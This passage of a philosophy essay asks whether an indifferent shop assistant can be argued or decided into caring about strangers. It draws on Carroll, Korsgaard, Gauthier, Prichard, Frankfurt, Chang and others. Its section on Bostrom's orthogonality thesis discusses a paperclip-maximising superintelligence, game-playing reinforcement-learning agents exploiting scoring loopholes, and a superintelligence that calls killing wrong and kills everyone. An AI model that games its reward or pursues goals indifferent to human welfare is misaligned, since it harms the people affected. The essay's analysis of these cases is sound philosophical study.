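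The account also needs the assistant's belief about its ideal self to be true. Smith was optimistic about this because he thought that all agents, whatever desires they began with, would end up with the same ones if they had full information and resolved the conflicts among their desires. As evidence, he pointed to the agreement that moral argument has produced so far. Richard Joyce accepted Smith's account of reasons but not the convergence, because the desires someone ends up with depend on the ones she started with. For example, two fully informed assistants might both want high sales. One is also mildly fond of its customers, so learning about the heater's fault creates a conflict, which it may resolve by withdrawing the heater. The other also wants accurate labels, so it corrects the label, and then its desires are as coherent as the first assistant's even though the two disagree about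 whether to sell the heater.

Street takes this further with a figure borrowed from Allan Gibbard, an "ideally coherent Caligula" who wants above all to make other people suffer. He has all the relevant information, makes no mistakes in reasoning, and has no other attitude that conflicts with his cruelty, so reflection would not make him kinder. Street accepts that he has most reason to torture people, because she thinks that what matters to an agent depends on that agent's own contingent attitudes. She also stresses that he would be very unlike anyone we know. The real emperor presumably wanted admiration and feared death, and he could have reasoned from either towards being less cruel.

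Smith could reply that Street has only stipulated that her Caligula is coherent. We can describe a man who has found the largest prime number, but that doesn't make him possible. Perhaps a full account of coherence would show that Caligula's outlook fails somewhere. But anyone who argues this has to identify the failure, and it can't just be that he doesn't mind hurting people. Until someone does, Joyce seems to have the better case against convergence for *all* agents. It is easier to believe that agents who start with a good deal in common would converge, as the weak reading of "presupposes" would predict.

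### Carroll's regress

All three philosophers rely on a learner who is moved by seeing a reason. The manager can't make the assistant into such a learner by stating the missing connection, between seeing a reason and being moved by it, as one more premise. Lewis Carroll's short 1895 dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* shows why. The Tortoise takes an argument from Euclid that goes roughly as follows.

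- (A) Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- (B) Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- (Z) Those two sides are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but doesn't yet accept that if they are true, Z must be true. He challenges Achilles to force him, logically, to accept Z. Achilles asks him to grant the missing conditional. The Tortoise willingly grants it and has it written down as C, but still doesn't accept Z. Achilles then asks him to grant that if A, B *and* C are true, Z must be true. This becomes D, and the Tortoise still doesn't accept Z. When the narrator passes the spot some months later, they have written down about a thousand steps, and the Tortoise reckons there are several million to come.

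A and B already entail Z, so the argument doesn't need C or the further premises Achilles adds. But the Tortoise doesn't infer Z from A and B. Inferring is something a reasoner does, and when Achilles writes "if these are true, that is true" in his notebook, he only gives the Tortoise another premise to infer from.

The manager can run into the same difficulty. She first tells the assistant that the heater will burn the buyer and that the burn will hurt. The assistant believes both facts and still reaches for the heater.

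Suppose someone the assistant trusts on such matters tells it that it should care about a customer's pain. The assistant accepts this and stores it with what it knows about the returns policy. The speaker adds that if it should care about someone's pain, it shouldn't sell them a heater that will cause them pain. The assistant agrees and correctly concludes that it shouldn't sell the customer the heater, but sells it anyway. The speaker could then tell it that it should do what it concludes it should do, but it would agree with that as well and could still sell the heater.

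Unlike the Tortoise, the assistant draws every conclusion it should, but it fails to act on its judgment about what to do. *Constructivism and particularism* nevertheless holds that the lesson of the fable "carries straight across" from theoretical to practical reasoning, because the lesson is about the norms of reasoning in general. Philosophers disagree about what the lesson is. *What Carroll's Tortoise Actually Proves* (2013) rejects two earlier accounts of what such arguments establish about rationality and defends a third. But the manager's difficulty depends only on a modest version of the lesson, which is that wherever the assistant gets stuck, another sentence will help only if the assistant is disposed to respond to sentences of that kind.

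Saying "You should care about her pain" can be useful. An assistant that acts on its conclusions but has never considered whether strangers count might change its conduct on hearing it. Similarly, Achilles could usefully mention C to someone who hadn't noticed that Z follows. The remark about her pain fails when a teacher uses it to create the disposition a learner must already have for it to work.

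### Railton's use of the parallel

Peter Railton used a regress of this kind to argue against Korsgaard. She holds that to act for a reason, a person must recognise something as a reason and be moved by that recognition. She imagines someone conditioned to put a coin in a pencil sharpener whenever he wants a drink. A belief and a desire cause his action, but he isn't reasoning. Conditioning him to use a drinks machine instead would make his behaviour more useful but wouldn't make him more rational.

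McAninch (2015) describes a worry, raised by Railton and others, that this requirement leads to a vicious regress. The man's recognition of a reason might itself be a product of conditioning. If he needs a further recognition to make the first one his own, that one might be a product of conditioning too. At some point he has to respond to something as a reason without first judging that he should. Korsgaard's later appeal to principles that are part of what it is to act can be read as an attempt to stop the regress, but McAninch thinks it undermines her requirement. If people can follow those principles without first recognising a reason to, they should be able to act for ordinary reasons in the same way.

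This helps the manager. An assistant that puts the heater back as soon as it sees that someone would get burned can still be acting for a reason, even if it never thinks "this is a reason". It has to respond to the fact that the person will be hurt, but it doesn't have to accept that it should care about their pain.

In *On the Hypothetical and Non-Hypothetical in Reasoning about Belief and Action*, Railton (1997) does not conclude that everything depends on what the agent happens to want. He begins with the usual view of reasons for belief, on which two people with the same evidence and background beliefs have the same reasons to believe something, however different their goals. He looks for a basis for this in what it is to believe something, and then for a similar basis for reasons to act in what it is to act. Someone who gave evidence no weight at all would arguably have no beliefs about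 the matter, rather than bad ones. If being an agent likewise involved giving some weight to other people's pain, the assistant couldn't be an agent and remain indifferent to that pain.

Action may not support as much as belief does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that an internalist might resist the comparison between the two by holding that belief by its nature aims at truth, while action by its nature aims at satisfying some desire of the agent. If so, being an agent would commit the assistant to pursuing its own aims competently, which it can do while selling the heater.

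### Yudkowsky on minds that no argument moves

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, applied Carroll's dialogue to artificial minds in his post *Created Already In Motion* (2008). He imagines a mind that believes that if a toddler is on the train tracks, pulling them off is "fuzzle" (an invented word), and that a toddler is on the tracks. It can infer that pulling the toddler off is fuzzle. But it won't act unless it also has a mechanism that passes whatever it believes to be fuzzle to the part that controls action. Yudkowsky calls this mechanism a "dynamic", meaning something that happens in a system rather than data the system stores.

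He then tries to supply the mechanism by argument. The mind could learn that acting on beliefs about what is fuzzle would be fuzzle, or even see a proof that minds with the mechanism are more fuzzle than minds without it. Neither would help unless the mind already tended to rewrite itself in a more fuzzle direction. The title comes from this point that a mind has to be "created already in motion", since nobody can argue a rock into having values.

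One reader objected in the comments that the dynamic would need a second dynamic to tell it to run, and so on without end. The reply in the thread was that dynamics do things and don't say things. That seems right, because the regress starts only if the mind has to read each rule and decide whether to apply it, and a dynamic runs without any such decision.

In the earlier post *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, Yudkowsky denied that any argument would persuade every possible mind. He first notes that around two to the power of a trillion minds could be specified in a trillion bits or less, so a claim about all of them has that many chances to be false. The number alone proves little, since all of the infinitely many even numbers are divisible by two. His second argument is better. Suppose a mind accepts an argument when a certain transistor outputs +3 volts. Someone could build an almost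 identical mind in which, at that moment, a little grey man climbs out of a trapdoor under the transistor and sets the output to −3 volts. No law of physics prevents this. Whether an argument persuades therefore depends partly on the mind that hears it, and however good the argument is, it will fail to persuade some possible mind.

The same goes for reasoning about facts. Suppose two minds see four red balls and one white ball drawn from a barrel. One puts the probability that the next ball is red at 5/7, and the other puts it at 2/7. Both can be following Bayes's rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, if they began with different assumptions about the barrel. Yudkowsky took this to show that an argument can be valid without being able to convince every possible mind, though he allowed that some arguments might compel every neurologically intact human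 being. So failing to convince every possible mind doesn't make moral arguments worse than other arguments. Korsgaard could accept that valid arguments don't convince every possible mind, since she claims only that reasons move *rational* agents, and she needn't count the mind with the trapdoor as one. The manager needs even less, because she has only one assistant to persuade.

### What the regress proves

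Carroll's own case suggests that the regress doesn't show that a learner must already hold the very value being taught. If it did show this, it would establish the strong reading. The Tortoise needs a disposition to infer, but he doesn't need to believe Z before he can infer it. With one general habit of inference, he could reach many conclusions he had never thought of.

Yudkowsky's mechanism is general in the same way. It leads the mind to act on anything it believes to be fuzzle, whether that is rescuing toddlers or withdrawing heaters. A mind with this mechanism that had never cared about shoppers could begin to protect them after a good argument that protecting them is fuzzle. One reader of the post thought people learn morality in much the same way: some things already move us to act, we learn a word for things of that type, and when someone tells us the word also applies to something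 new, we act on that too.

The regress supports the strong reading only if each value needs its own mechanism, so that whatever makes a learner respond to a toddler's danger does not make it respond to a shopper's. Some minds may work that way, but we would have to discover that by studying them, and Carroll's dialogue gives no reason to expect it.

The regress doesn't prove the formal reading either. It shows only that a learner needs some disposition to respond, while the formal reading claims that general dispositions of reasoning are enough. An assistant with Yudkowsky's mechanism would still have to come to believe that sparing the buyer is fuzzle, and what would convince it depends on how it uses the word. If it applies "fuzzle" to whatever the manager approves of, evidence of her approval will convince it, but a description of the burn won't. If it counts suffering as relevant, the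 description may be enough, but then it already gives suffering a role in deciding what to do, as we would expect on the weak reading.

### Would a more intelligent learner care?

If the philosopher Nick Bostrom is right, even a much more intelligent assistant might not see why strangers matter. His orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal pursued for its own sake. "Intelligence" here means skill at achieving goals, whatever they are. In his best-known example, a superintelligence (a system far more intelligent than any human) whose only final goal is to maximise the number of paperclips turns everything, including people, into paperclips.

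In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung examines two arguments against the thesis. One is that moral thinking is part of thinking well. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that if humans can ask whether their goals make sense, a superintelligence could too, and it should then notice that making paperclips isn't a worthwhile goal. Railton suggests, partly from evidence about psychopaths, that learning to respond to ethically relevant features of a situation and learning to respond to evidence may depend on each other. If so, it might be hard to remove a system's capacity for the ethical kind of learning without damaging its general intelligence.

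Dung answers that the thesis separates intelligence from goals but not from moral reasoning. A superintelligence might write the world's best ethics papers and have no interest in doing what they recommend. If its goal were to make paperclips, it might be able to reconsider that goal but have no motive to change it, since it would probably make fewer paperclips if it stopped wanting them.

This reply relies on the dilemma's first premise, that something can motivate a superintelligence only if it serves goals the system already has, and Dung makes his conclusion conditional on that premise. Nagel, Korsgaard and Smith all reject it, so it can't be used against them without further support. Dung considers the related objection that humans often reflect on their final goals and change them. He replies that our truly final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we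 don't revise. That seems too convenient, because it implies that nothing people do reconsider, from careers to religions, is a final goal. His other, more persuasive reply is that humans and AI systems are very different, and that intelligence may be independent of goals in AI systems even if it isn't in us.

The other argument against the thesis comes from Olle Häggström, who combines three claims: that there are objective moral truths, that we can know them, and that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is to some extent motivated to do it. If these claims are true, a superintelligence would know the moral truths and so be motivated to act on them. The first and third claims have many defenders. In a 2020 survey of philosophers that Dung cites, about 65% of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards the first, moral realism, and about 41% accepted or leaned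 towards the third, internalism about moral judgment. Dung notes that realists are probably less likely than others to be internalists, so fewer people will hold both views than these figures might suggest.

Many internalists hold only that moral judgment motivates people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a superintelligence may be neither. But Dung argues that even the strongest version of internalism doesn't help, because it is a claim about what counts as a moral judgment. An internalist can accept that a professor of ethics might discuss duty brilliantly and feel no pull towards it. She would deny that he sincerely judges that he ought to do anything, and might say that he uses "ought" in inverted commas. Similarly, internalism doesn't rule out a superintelligence that announces "killing is wrong" and then kills everyone. It implies only that the remark wasn't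 a genuine moral judgment.

This is the more convincing of Dung's two replies because it doesn't rely on the disputed premise about motivation. It also applies to the shop example. An internalist could insist that the assistant never really judged that it shouldn't sell the heater. That would give the manager a more accurate description of her failure, but it wouldn't have prevented the sale.

Dung argues that to refute the orthogonality thesis, one would have to show that certain abilities *require* certain goals. He finds some evidence against this in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to maximize its reward under a scoring rule that its designers choose. Game-playing systems have become very good at collecting points through loopholes, in some cases by moving in circles indefinitely instead of playing the game as intended. Their skill didn't lead them to a more sensible aim.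 But these skills are narrow, and as Dung says, it remains an open question whether training with just any scoring rule could produce the ability to handle a wide range of complicated real-world tasks. If it couldn't, broad competence would place some limits on a system's goals, though those limits might still allow it to be indifferent to strangers.

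## Can one decide to adopt the moral point of view?

An assistant that no argument can persuade might still be able to adopt a value by deciding to. People decide to give up smoking or learn Portuguese, often without feeling much enthusiasm. So the manager could stop trying to convince the assistant that the burn matters, and instead ask it to decide that strangers count from now on. A learner that could do this wouldn't have to care about strangers beforehand, because it could create that concern itself.

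The assistant might fairly ask why it should decide to adopt the moral point of view, and a moral reason won't yet mean anything to it. Even if it decides to for some other reason, it may adopt a new policy about heaters without becoming more concerned for buyers.

The phrase "the moral point of view" became common largely through Kurt Baier's 1958 book of that name. Nielsen (1999), in *Moral Point of View Theories*, explains that for Baier, someone who takes this point of view treats moral rules as rules for people who are all equally important, and judges as an impartial observer would, giving her own interests no extra weight merely because they are hers. Critics complained that this describes the outlook of modern liberal societies and leaves out Aristotle, Nietzsche and the Icelandic sagas. Bloomfield (2019), in *Moral Point of View*, also describes a looser sense, in which anyone who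 lives by some supreme set of principles has a moral point of view, Hitler as much as Gandhi. The assistant may already have one in that sense, if doing its job accurately is its highest rule, but the manager wants it to adopt Baier's.

### Prichard's dilemma

H. A. Prichard thought nobody could give a satisfactory reason for living morally. In *Does Moral Philosophy Rest on a Mistake?* (1912), he described a person who has grown up feeling various obligations, notices how much he gives up to meet them, begins to wonder whether he really has to pay his debts and keep his promises, and wants proof that he does. Prichard thought every attempt to prove it appeals either to the person's own happiness or to the goodness of something in the action or its results.

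Suppose a man asks whether he ought to keep his promises, and someone shows him that he will be happier if he does. If the argument works, he will want to keep them, but he still won't know whether he *ought* to. Prichard found this mistake in Plato, Butler and Mill, among others. The manager also appeals to self-interest when she tells the assistant that cheated buyers don't come back.

She might say instead that it is good for people to have uninjured hands. Prichard replied that this doesn't show what anyone ought to do unless we add that whatever is good ought to exist, and the doubter has no reason to grant that. He also denied that hurting people is wrong because pain is bad. If that were the reason, he argued, hurting oneself would be just as wrong, but we think someone who does so wantonly is merely foolish. This argument is weak, because people who hurt themselves have consented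 to it, unlike most people hurt by others. But the assistant can still accept that uninjured hands are good and ask what that has to do with its sales.

Philosophers often reduce this to a dilemma: a moral reason for being moral assumes what it is supposed to justify, and a self-interested reason doesn't answer the question. According to Nielsen, Stephen Toulmin concluded that "Why should I be moral?" isn't a real question. If the "should" is moral, it is like asking why emerald things are green. If it is prudential, the speaker is asking for a self-interested reason to act against his self-interest.

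Prichard was discussing proof, however, and the manager is trying to teach. He complained that a self-interested answer "only makes us want" to keep our engagements, but she would be satisfied if the assistant wanted to spare the buyer. Her problem is that a self-interested answer makes the assistant want returning customers instead. The dilemma also leaves out motives that are neither moral nor self-interested, such as the affection for a few people that Williams thought an amoralist could extend to strangers.

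Prichard did give reasons a limited role, which was to complete the description of an act. A man may see no point in giving someone a present until he remembers that she once did him a kindness, or see nothing wrong with telling a story until he realises that it will hurt somebody in the audience. Once the description is complete, Prichard thought, we see the obligation directly, as we see that a three-sided figure must have three angles. If we later doubt the obligation, he thought we should work through it again, as we would a sum. We do this by getting into the situation that gives rise to the obligation, or imagining it vividly, and then using our capacity for moral thinking.

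So Prichard would approve of "It will burn the buyer", because it completes the description of the sale. If the assistant still saw nothing wrong, he would tell the manager to stop arguing and introduce the assistant to someone with a burned hand. But he admitted that only a developed moral being can appreciate an obligation, and he said little about how anyone becomes one.

### Baier's choice between two worlds

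Baier agreed that someone who asks why he should be moral wants more than a moral reason. SIUE's *Baier*, a set of course notes from Southern Illinois University Edwardsville, calls justifying morality with moral reasons a validation and justifying it with other reasons a vindication. Baier attempted a vindication by comparing two worlds a person might choose to live in. In one, everybody follows self-interest, and life sinks into what Thomas Hobbes called the state of nature, where nobody is safe. In the other, everybody lets moral rules overrule self-interest. Anyone who wanted a good life would choose the moral world, so there seems to be a self-interested reason to put moral reasons first.

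But a selfish person would do best by being immoral while everyone else is moral. The assistant, for example, has good reason to want other shops to withdraw faulty heaters, since it might want to buy a heater one day, but it can want this and still sell its own faulty ones. Baier's defenders can reply that the choice is between rules for everyone, with no exceptions. However, a person who agrees to consider only such rules has already stopped treating himself as special, which is a large part of taking the moral point of view.

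Gauthier (1967), in *Morality and Advantage*, thought Baier had answered the wrong question. Baier's argument shows why we should all be moral if the alternative is that none of us is, but it would give an individual a reason to be moral only if everyone else would make the same choice. Brown (1986), in *Overriding Reasons and Reasons to be Moral*, likewise argues that Baier failed to show that reason alone requires us to put moral reasons above self-interested ones.

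William Frankena, who had defended a theory of the moral point of view, conceded in 1983 that neither he nor anyone else with such a theory could show that being moral is part of the rational life. Nielsen thinks this concedes too much, because Baier and others have shown that a person can be both moral and fully rational, though not that rationality requires being moral. A free rider, who benefits from other people's restraint but shows none himself, need not be making a mistake. Nielsen concludes that if we push our deliberations far enough, we may "just have to decide" what sort of people we want to be. He adds that this seldom happens, because in a reasonably stable society decent conduct is usually also in a person's own interest.

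Nielsen's position is plausible, and it allows the decision the manager wants. If reason permits the assistant to consider strangers' interests, the assistant can decide to do so without being irrational. But it can also decide not to, and Nielsen gives it no basis for choosing.

### Choosing without criteria

R. M. Hare had described a decision of this sort in *The Language of Morals* (1952). Suppose someone asks you to justify something you did. You could describe its effects and the principles behind it, then the effects of living by those principles, until you had described a whole way of life. If he still asks why he should live like that, Hare thought, you have nothing left to tell him and he must make up his own mind. Hare called this a decision of principle and denied that it would be arbitrary, since the person would have considered everything that could bear on it.

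That is a good answer to anyone who thinks such decisions must be careless, but it doesn't help when two people consider exactly the same facts and reach opposite decisions. The assistant could study a complete description of a life spent looking after strangers, understand it perfectly, and still prefer its present life.

Hare also held that moral judgments are universalizable, meaning that anyone who says "I ought to sell this" must accept that anybody else in exactly the same position ought to sell too. This requirement excludes some principles. Bloomfield imagines a man who thinks he should always serve his own interests and everyone else should be fair and generous, because that makes them easier to exploit. The man can't universalize his principle, but Bloomfield points out that he does have a rule to live by, so a definition of morality that excludes him already assumes an answer to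 a moral question. According to Bloomfield, Alasdair MacIntyre made a similar complaint in 1957, when he argued that Hare had begged the question against existentialists. An indifferent assistant could also satisfy the requirement by expecting no concern from other sellers, just as it could answer Nagel.

MacIntyre later raised a deeper problem when discussing Søren Kierkegaard in *After Virtue* (1981). Kierkegaard's *Either/Or* (1843) pairs the papers of a young man who lives an "aesthetic" life, pursuing whatever interests him, with the letters of a judge who recommends the "ethical" life of marriage and duty. MacIntyre thought Kierkegaard was presenting a choice without criteria, since a reason for the ethical life would matter only to someone who had already chosen it. *Macintyre's Critique of Kierkegaard Revisited* reports that MacIntyre found this inconsistent, because the ethical life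 is supposed to have authority over the person who lives it, and it can have authority only if there are reasons for it.

Suppose the assistant decides, for no reason, that strangers count. The next morning a customer offers twice the usual price for a faulty heater. If strangers count only because the assistant decided that they do, it can reverse the decision whenever keeping to it would lose money, so the decision has no authority over the assistant.

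As MacIntyre reads him, the judge in *Either/Or* thinks that anyone who chooses in earnest will end up choosing the ethical, because the passion of serious choice will lead him to it. MacIntyre thinks this is false. He mentions young men who survived the massacres of the First World War and resolved, in earnest, that nothing would ever matter to them again.

Some of Kierkegaard's defenders find reasons for the ethical life in the judge's letters. Others say the choice concerns whether a person makes moral distinctions his own and takes responsibility for living by them, and was never meant to give morality its authority. Compaijen, who holds an internalist view of reasons like Williams's, argues that earlier attempts to defend Kierkegaard against the charge of irrationality have failed. Whatever Kierkegaard meant, a choice to live by a standard whose authority one already accepts is much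 easier to understand than a choice that creates that authority. A man who has long believed he should visit his father, but never goes, can decide to start. The indifferent assistant isn't in his position, because it doesn't yet accept that the buyer has any claim on it.

### Gauthier's bargain

In a 1967 paper, Gauthier explained how morality could benefit everyone and still be a bad choice for each person. He imagined two hostile nations that sign a disarmament pact. Each would most like to break the pact while the other keeps it. Next best is for both to keep it, then for both to break it, and the worst outcome is to disarm alone. Gauthier gave only this ranking, but the reasoning is easier to follow with numbers, so suppose the outcomes are worth 5, 3, 1 and 0 to a nation.

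| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| You defect | 5 | 1 |

If each nation can see what the other does, prudence is enough to preserve the pact. A nation that cheats will gain briefly, but the other will retaliate, and the cheat will end up with 1 instead of 3. If cheating is secret, each nation does better by cheating whether or not the other does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the other keeps the pact, and 1 instead of 0 if the other cheats. Both therefore cheat, and each gets 1 when it could have had 3.

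Gauthier concluded from this that a person who needs a non-moral reason for being moral "cannot have it". Someone who keeps moral rules even when nobody could find out gains from other people's restraint, but never from his own.

Gauthier was more hopeful in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), where he asked which disposition benefits a person rather than which act does. Someone with a cooperative disposition keeps agreements with people she expects to keep them, even when cheating would benefit her more. Other people can often tell something about her disposition in advance, and they won't make agreements with someone who seems likely to cheat.

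Suppose everyone you deal with is cooperative, and they recognise a defector with probability *q*. If you are cooperative, you get 3. If you are a defector, you get 1 when they recognise you and 5 when they don't, so your average is *q* + 5(1 − *q*) = 5 − 4*q*. The cooperative disposition does better when 3 > 5 − 4*q*, which means *q* is greater than one half. A defector averages 1.8 if they recognise four defectors in five, and 4.2 if they recognise one in five.

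The threshold rises when some of the people you meet are defectors. Suppose half of them are, that you recognise a defector with the same probability, *q*, that others would recognise you as one, and that you get 0 when a defector fools you. As a cooperator, you get 3 from each meeting with another cooperator and an average of *q* from each meeting with a defector, or 1.5 + 0.5*q* overall. As a defector, you get an average of 5 − 4*q* from each meeting with a cooperator and 1 from each meeting with another defector, or 3 − 2*q* overall. You now do better as a cooperator only when *q* is greater than 0.6. Whether a person gains by becoming cooperative may therefore depend on how many of the people around them already are.

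This reason for being cooperative doesn't beg the question, since it appeals only to outcomes the person already prefers. But it depends on whether others can tell who is cooperative, and a buyer who sees a sealed box and a polite assistant may have very little idea what the assistant is like. The reason also covers only people who have something to offer. Gauthier accepted that a morality based on mutual advantage doesn't protect animals or people too severely disabled to take part in the bargain. Someone lying hurt in the street can't make an agreement with the assistant either.

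Above all, the argument gives the assistant no reason to care about the buyer. A seller who cared about burns wouldn't value a successful deception at 5, because it would lead to a burn. Gauthier's cooperator still values it at 5, but passes it up to be someone others will deal with. Clark (2003), in *Why Be Moral?*, borrows Gauthier's definition of rationality as doing one's best to fulfil one's preferences, and describes a rational being as one that maximises self-interest. But preferences can include the welfare of strangers. Gauthier's argument takes a person's preferences as they are, and gives her no reason to start caring about strangers if she doesn't already.

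Gauthier recognised this in 1967 when he described a "prudent but trustworthy" man, who keeps any agreement that remains to his advantage overall, even when he could gain more by secretly cheating on it. Suppose one of the nations unexpectedly develops a perfect missile defence and would now be better off without the pact. It will break the pact if it is only as trustworthy as this man, whereas a more fully trustworthy nation would keep its word. Gauthier observed that the prudent but trustworthy man has no real concern for others' advantage or for fairness.

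### Reasons of the wrong kind

Suppose that customers are good judges of character, so the assistant would profit from really caring about them. This gives it an excellent reason to care, but it probably could not start caring *for* that reason.

In philosophers' standard example of the difficulty, a demon threatens to torture you unless you admire him. The threat gives you a strong reason to want to admire him, but it doesn't make him admirable. If you learned that he had once risked his life for somebody, that would at least count in favour of his being admirable. The threat is a reason of the wrong kind, because it concerns the benefits of having the attitude. Reasons of the right kind show that the attitude's object deserves it. The problem first troubled philosophers who wanted to define value in terms of reasons, because if being admirable just means that there are reasons to admire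 you, the demon can make himself admirable by threatening you.

Many philosophers conclude that the threat is only a reason to want or try to admire the demon, not a reason to admire him. Others say that it is a reason to admire him, but one we can't respond to directly. Pamela Hieronymi's explanation works on either view. Someone who admires the demon has in effect concluded that he is worth admiring, and the threat has no bearing on whether he is. Similarly, someone who cares about the buyer takes what happens to her to matter. The burn has a bearing on whether it matters, but the value of 5 − 4*q* doesn't.

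Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle (1983) suggests that intentions are no easier to control than admiration, even though people routinely form them at will. An eccentric billionaire shows you a toxin that will make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. If a reliable brain scanner confirms that you have the intention, the money will be in your account by morning, and you are then free to change your mind. You may not hypnotise yourself or arrange a penalty for failing to drink.

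A million dollars is well worth a day's illness, and to get it you only have to intend to drink the toxin, not actually drink it. But you know that by tomorrow afternoon you will either have the money or not, and that drinking the toxin will then only make you ill for a day. This makes it hard to sincerely intend to drink it. Kavka concluded that our intentions depend on our reasons for doing what we intend, and that the benefits of having an intention can't replace those reasons.

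The assistant that wants Gauthier's cooperative disposition has a similar problem. It would benefit from being disposed to refuse a secret, lucrative sale, but it can foresee, when it tries to acquire the disposition, that actually refusing will gain it nothing. Gauthier argued that a rational person could intend to drink the toxin and then drink it, because she would be carrying out a plan that leaves her better off than having no plan. If he is right, she can get the money, but she still drinks for the sake of the plan and has not come to value drinking toxin for itself.

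Prichard made a similar point. A man can decide to pay his bills, and he does what he ought even if he pays because he fears the county court. But he can't decide to pay them from a particular motive, because he would have to be moved towards being moved, which Prichard thought impossible. Likewise, the manager can get the assistant to decide not to sell the heater, but if Prichard is right, it can't decide to be moved by the burn, as she hoped it would.

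### Deciding and caring

Harry Frankfurt's essay *The Importance of What We Care About* (1982) explains why caring doesn't simply follow from a decision. Someone who cares about a thing is invested in it, so he stands to lose when it suffers and gain when it flourishes. Caring also has to last, whereas a decision takes a moment. A man may decide on New Year's Eve to care about his garden, and even keep up the weeding, yet discover by March that he doesn't care whether the roses die.

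What we care about can also stop us from carrying out our decisions. Frankfurt used the term "volitional necessity" for cases in which a person can't bring himself to do something, although nothing outside him prevents it. In one of his examples, a mother concludes after careful thought that it would be best to give up her child for adoption, and decides to do so. When the time comes, she finds that she can't. She still believes adoption would be best, but her love for the child limits what she can will, and she didn't choose that limit.

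Decisions may still influence love. The mother presumably made many decisions, about feeding and getting up at night, that helped make her love what it is. But if she could stop loving the child by deciding to, she could easily have gone through with the adoption. The indifferent assistant would have to start caring by deciding to, and it would be surprising if that worked better.

Buss (2022), in *Personal ideals and the ideal of rational agency*, explains what is missing when someone has only made the decision. A woman who has taken to heart the ideal of being a good enough daughter will see her mother's illness as a reason to make sure her mother gets proper care. She doesn't usually think about the ideal. It explains why she sees the illness as a reason, but it isn't one of her reasons for acting.

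Buss contrasts her with a "normative fetishist", who wants to do whatever she has reason to do but, like Smith's moral fetishist, finds that no particular fact strikes her as a reason. If her wife is drowning, this person has to consult a principle to work out that she should jump in. Buss compares her to someone who can't see which of two lines is longer and has to measure them. Even if she did this very fast and was always right, she would still be unable to see what other people see.

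An assistant that has merely decided that strangers count is in much the same position. It can now combine the premise "Strangers count" with "It will burn her" to reach the right conclusion about the heater, but it sees the burn just as it did before. Buss allows that feeling the force of a general principle may lead someone to see particular facts as reasons. But the assistant couldn't decide to feel that force, even though it could decide to adopt the principle.

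Buss denies that anyone can simply decide what will count for her as a good way to be. People in a forest can decide to hunt for mushrooms, and once they have, it makes no sense for them to ask whether they are really hunting for foxes. But someone who wants to be a good mother can always ask whether a good mother would really let her daughter go to school in pyjamas, because she thinks there is something to get right. If the assistant treats "Strangers count" as a stipulation, like the decision to hunt for mushrooms, it will have nothing to get right, and its rule will lack the authority that MacIntyre said no choice made without criteria could provide.

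### Can a commitment create a reason?

Ruth Chang gives the will more power than this. She argues that our reasons sometimes fail to settle a choice. A woman may be unable to say that a career in law would be better or worse for her than a career in music, and yet the two may not be equally good, because a slightly higher salary in law wouldn't decide the matter. Chang calls such options "on a par". In such a case the woman can commit herself to music, and her commitment can turn certain facts into reasons for her when they weren't before. Similarly, when two people in love commit themselves to each other, the needs of each become a special sort of reason for the other.

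If Chang is right, the assistant could perhaps commit itself to the shop's customers and thereby make the burn a reason not to sell. One worry is that anybody could then create reasons for anything, and a man who committed himself to cruelty would have reason to be cruel. Chang avoids this by holding that a commitment can't override the reasons that exist independently of it, and can create new ones only where those don't settle what to do.

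This restriction also makes her view less useful to the manager. If the buyer's pain outweighs the profit regardless of what the assistant wills, the assistant already has sufficient reason not to sell without making a commitment. If the pain gives it no reason and the profit gives it some, its reasons favour the sale, so there is no tie for a commitment to break. Commitment matters most for someone who already sees several things as worth caring about, such as a nurse choosing between work with children and work with older people.

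A person can also fail to feel a reason that she created herself. New parents who have committed themselves wholeheartedly to a baby don't always feel moved at four in the morning. But their commitment still matters, because they will regard their indifference as a failure and try to remedy it. The assistant has never regarded its indifference as a failure. If it committed itself to buyers and was still unmoved by the burn, it would have at least some reason to look for a remedy.

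### Pascal's indirect route

Blaise Pascal faced what is now called the problem of the wrong kind of reason. In the *Pensées*, published in 1670 after his death, he argued that it is prudent to believe in God, because a believer could gain infinite happiness and would risk little. He then imagined a listener who accepts the argument and still can't believe. Pascal told him to learn from people who had once been in his position, and to begin as they did, by behaving as if he believed, taking holy water and having masses said. Pascal thought that this, rather than more proofs, would lead him to believe in time.

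Nobody can believe or care on command, but the advice only requires people to decide where to go and how to behave, and what they do repeatedly tends to change what they believe and care about. Prichard likewise thought that we can't have an obligation to act from courage, since we can't choose our motives at the time, but that we can have an obligation to *acquire* courage by doing things that will enable us to act bravely later. Aristotle's account of habituation and Agnes Callard's account of aspiration describe longer processes of this kind.

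A self-interested reason is good enough for starting on such a route. If customers can tell real concern from a careful imitation, then by Gauthier's arithmetic the assistant has a reason to want real concern, and wanting it is a reason of the right kind for enrolling in a first-aid course. The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions within Reason* (1988) that sincere feelings often benefit the people who have them because they are hard to fake. The learner needs some existing motive to begin, as the weak reading of "presupposes" says. But that motive doesn't have to resemble the value the learner ends up with, which most versions of that reading would not allow.

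Acting as if one cared can go wrong, however. An assistant that asks about customers' families to win their trust is practising both kindness and salesmanship, and may improve only at salesmanship. Pascal's method also works whether or not the result is good. Taking holy water and attending masses could presumably make someone believe in God whether or not God exists, and a young man who chooses violent friends and copies them may come to share their contempt for strangers. If the assistant has only drilled itself into a new reaction, it hasn't learned that the buyer matters, though she may well be safer.

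Choosing one's company can work better than drill if it brings one into contact with the right reasons. Suppose the assistant asks to spend its Saturdays with the colleague who handles complaints. She visits a man whose hand is still in bandages, notices that he can't open his post, and opens it for him. On the way out, she remarks that he was embarrassed to ask. The assistant decided to be there, and at first it was thinking of its reputation. But there it encounters the burn and someone to whom the burn plainly matters, the same considerations that the manager had been trying to explain to it. Prichard recommended the same approach for people in doubt about an obligation.

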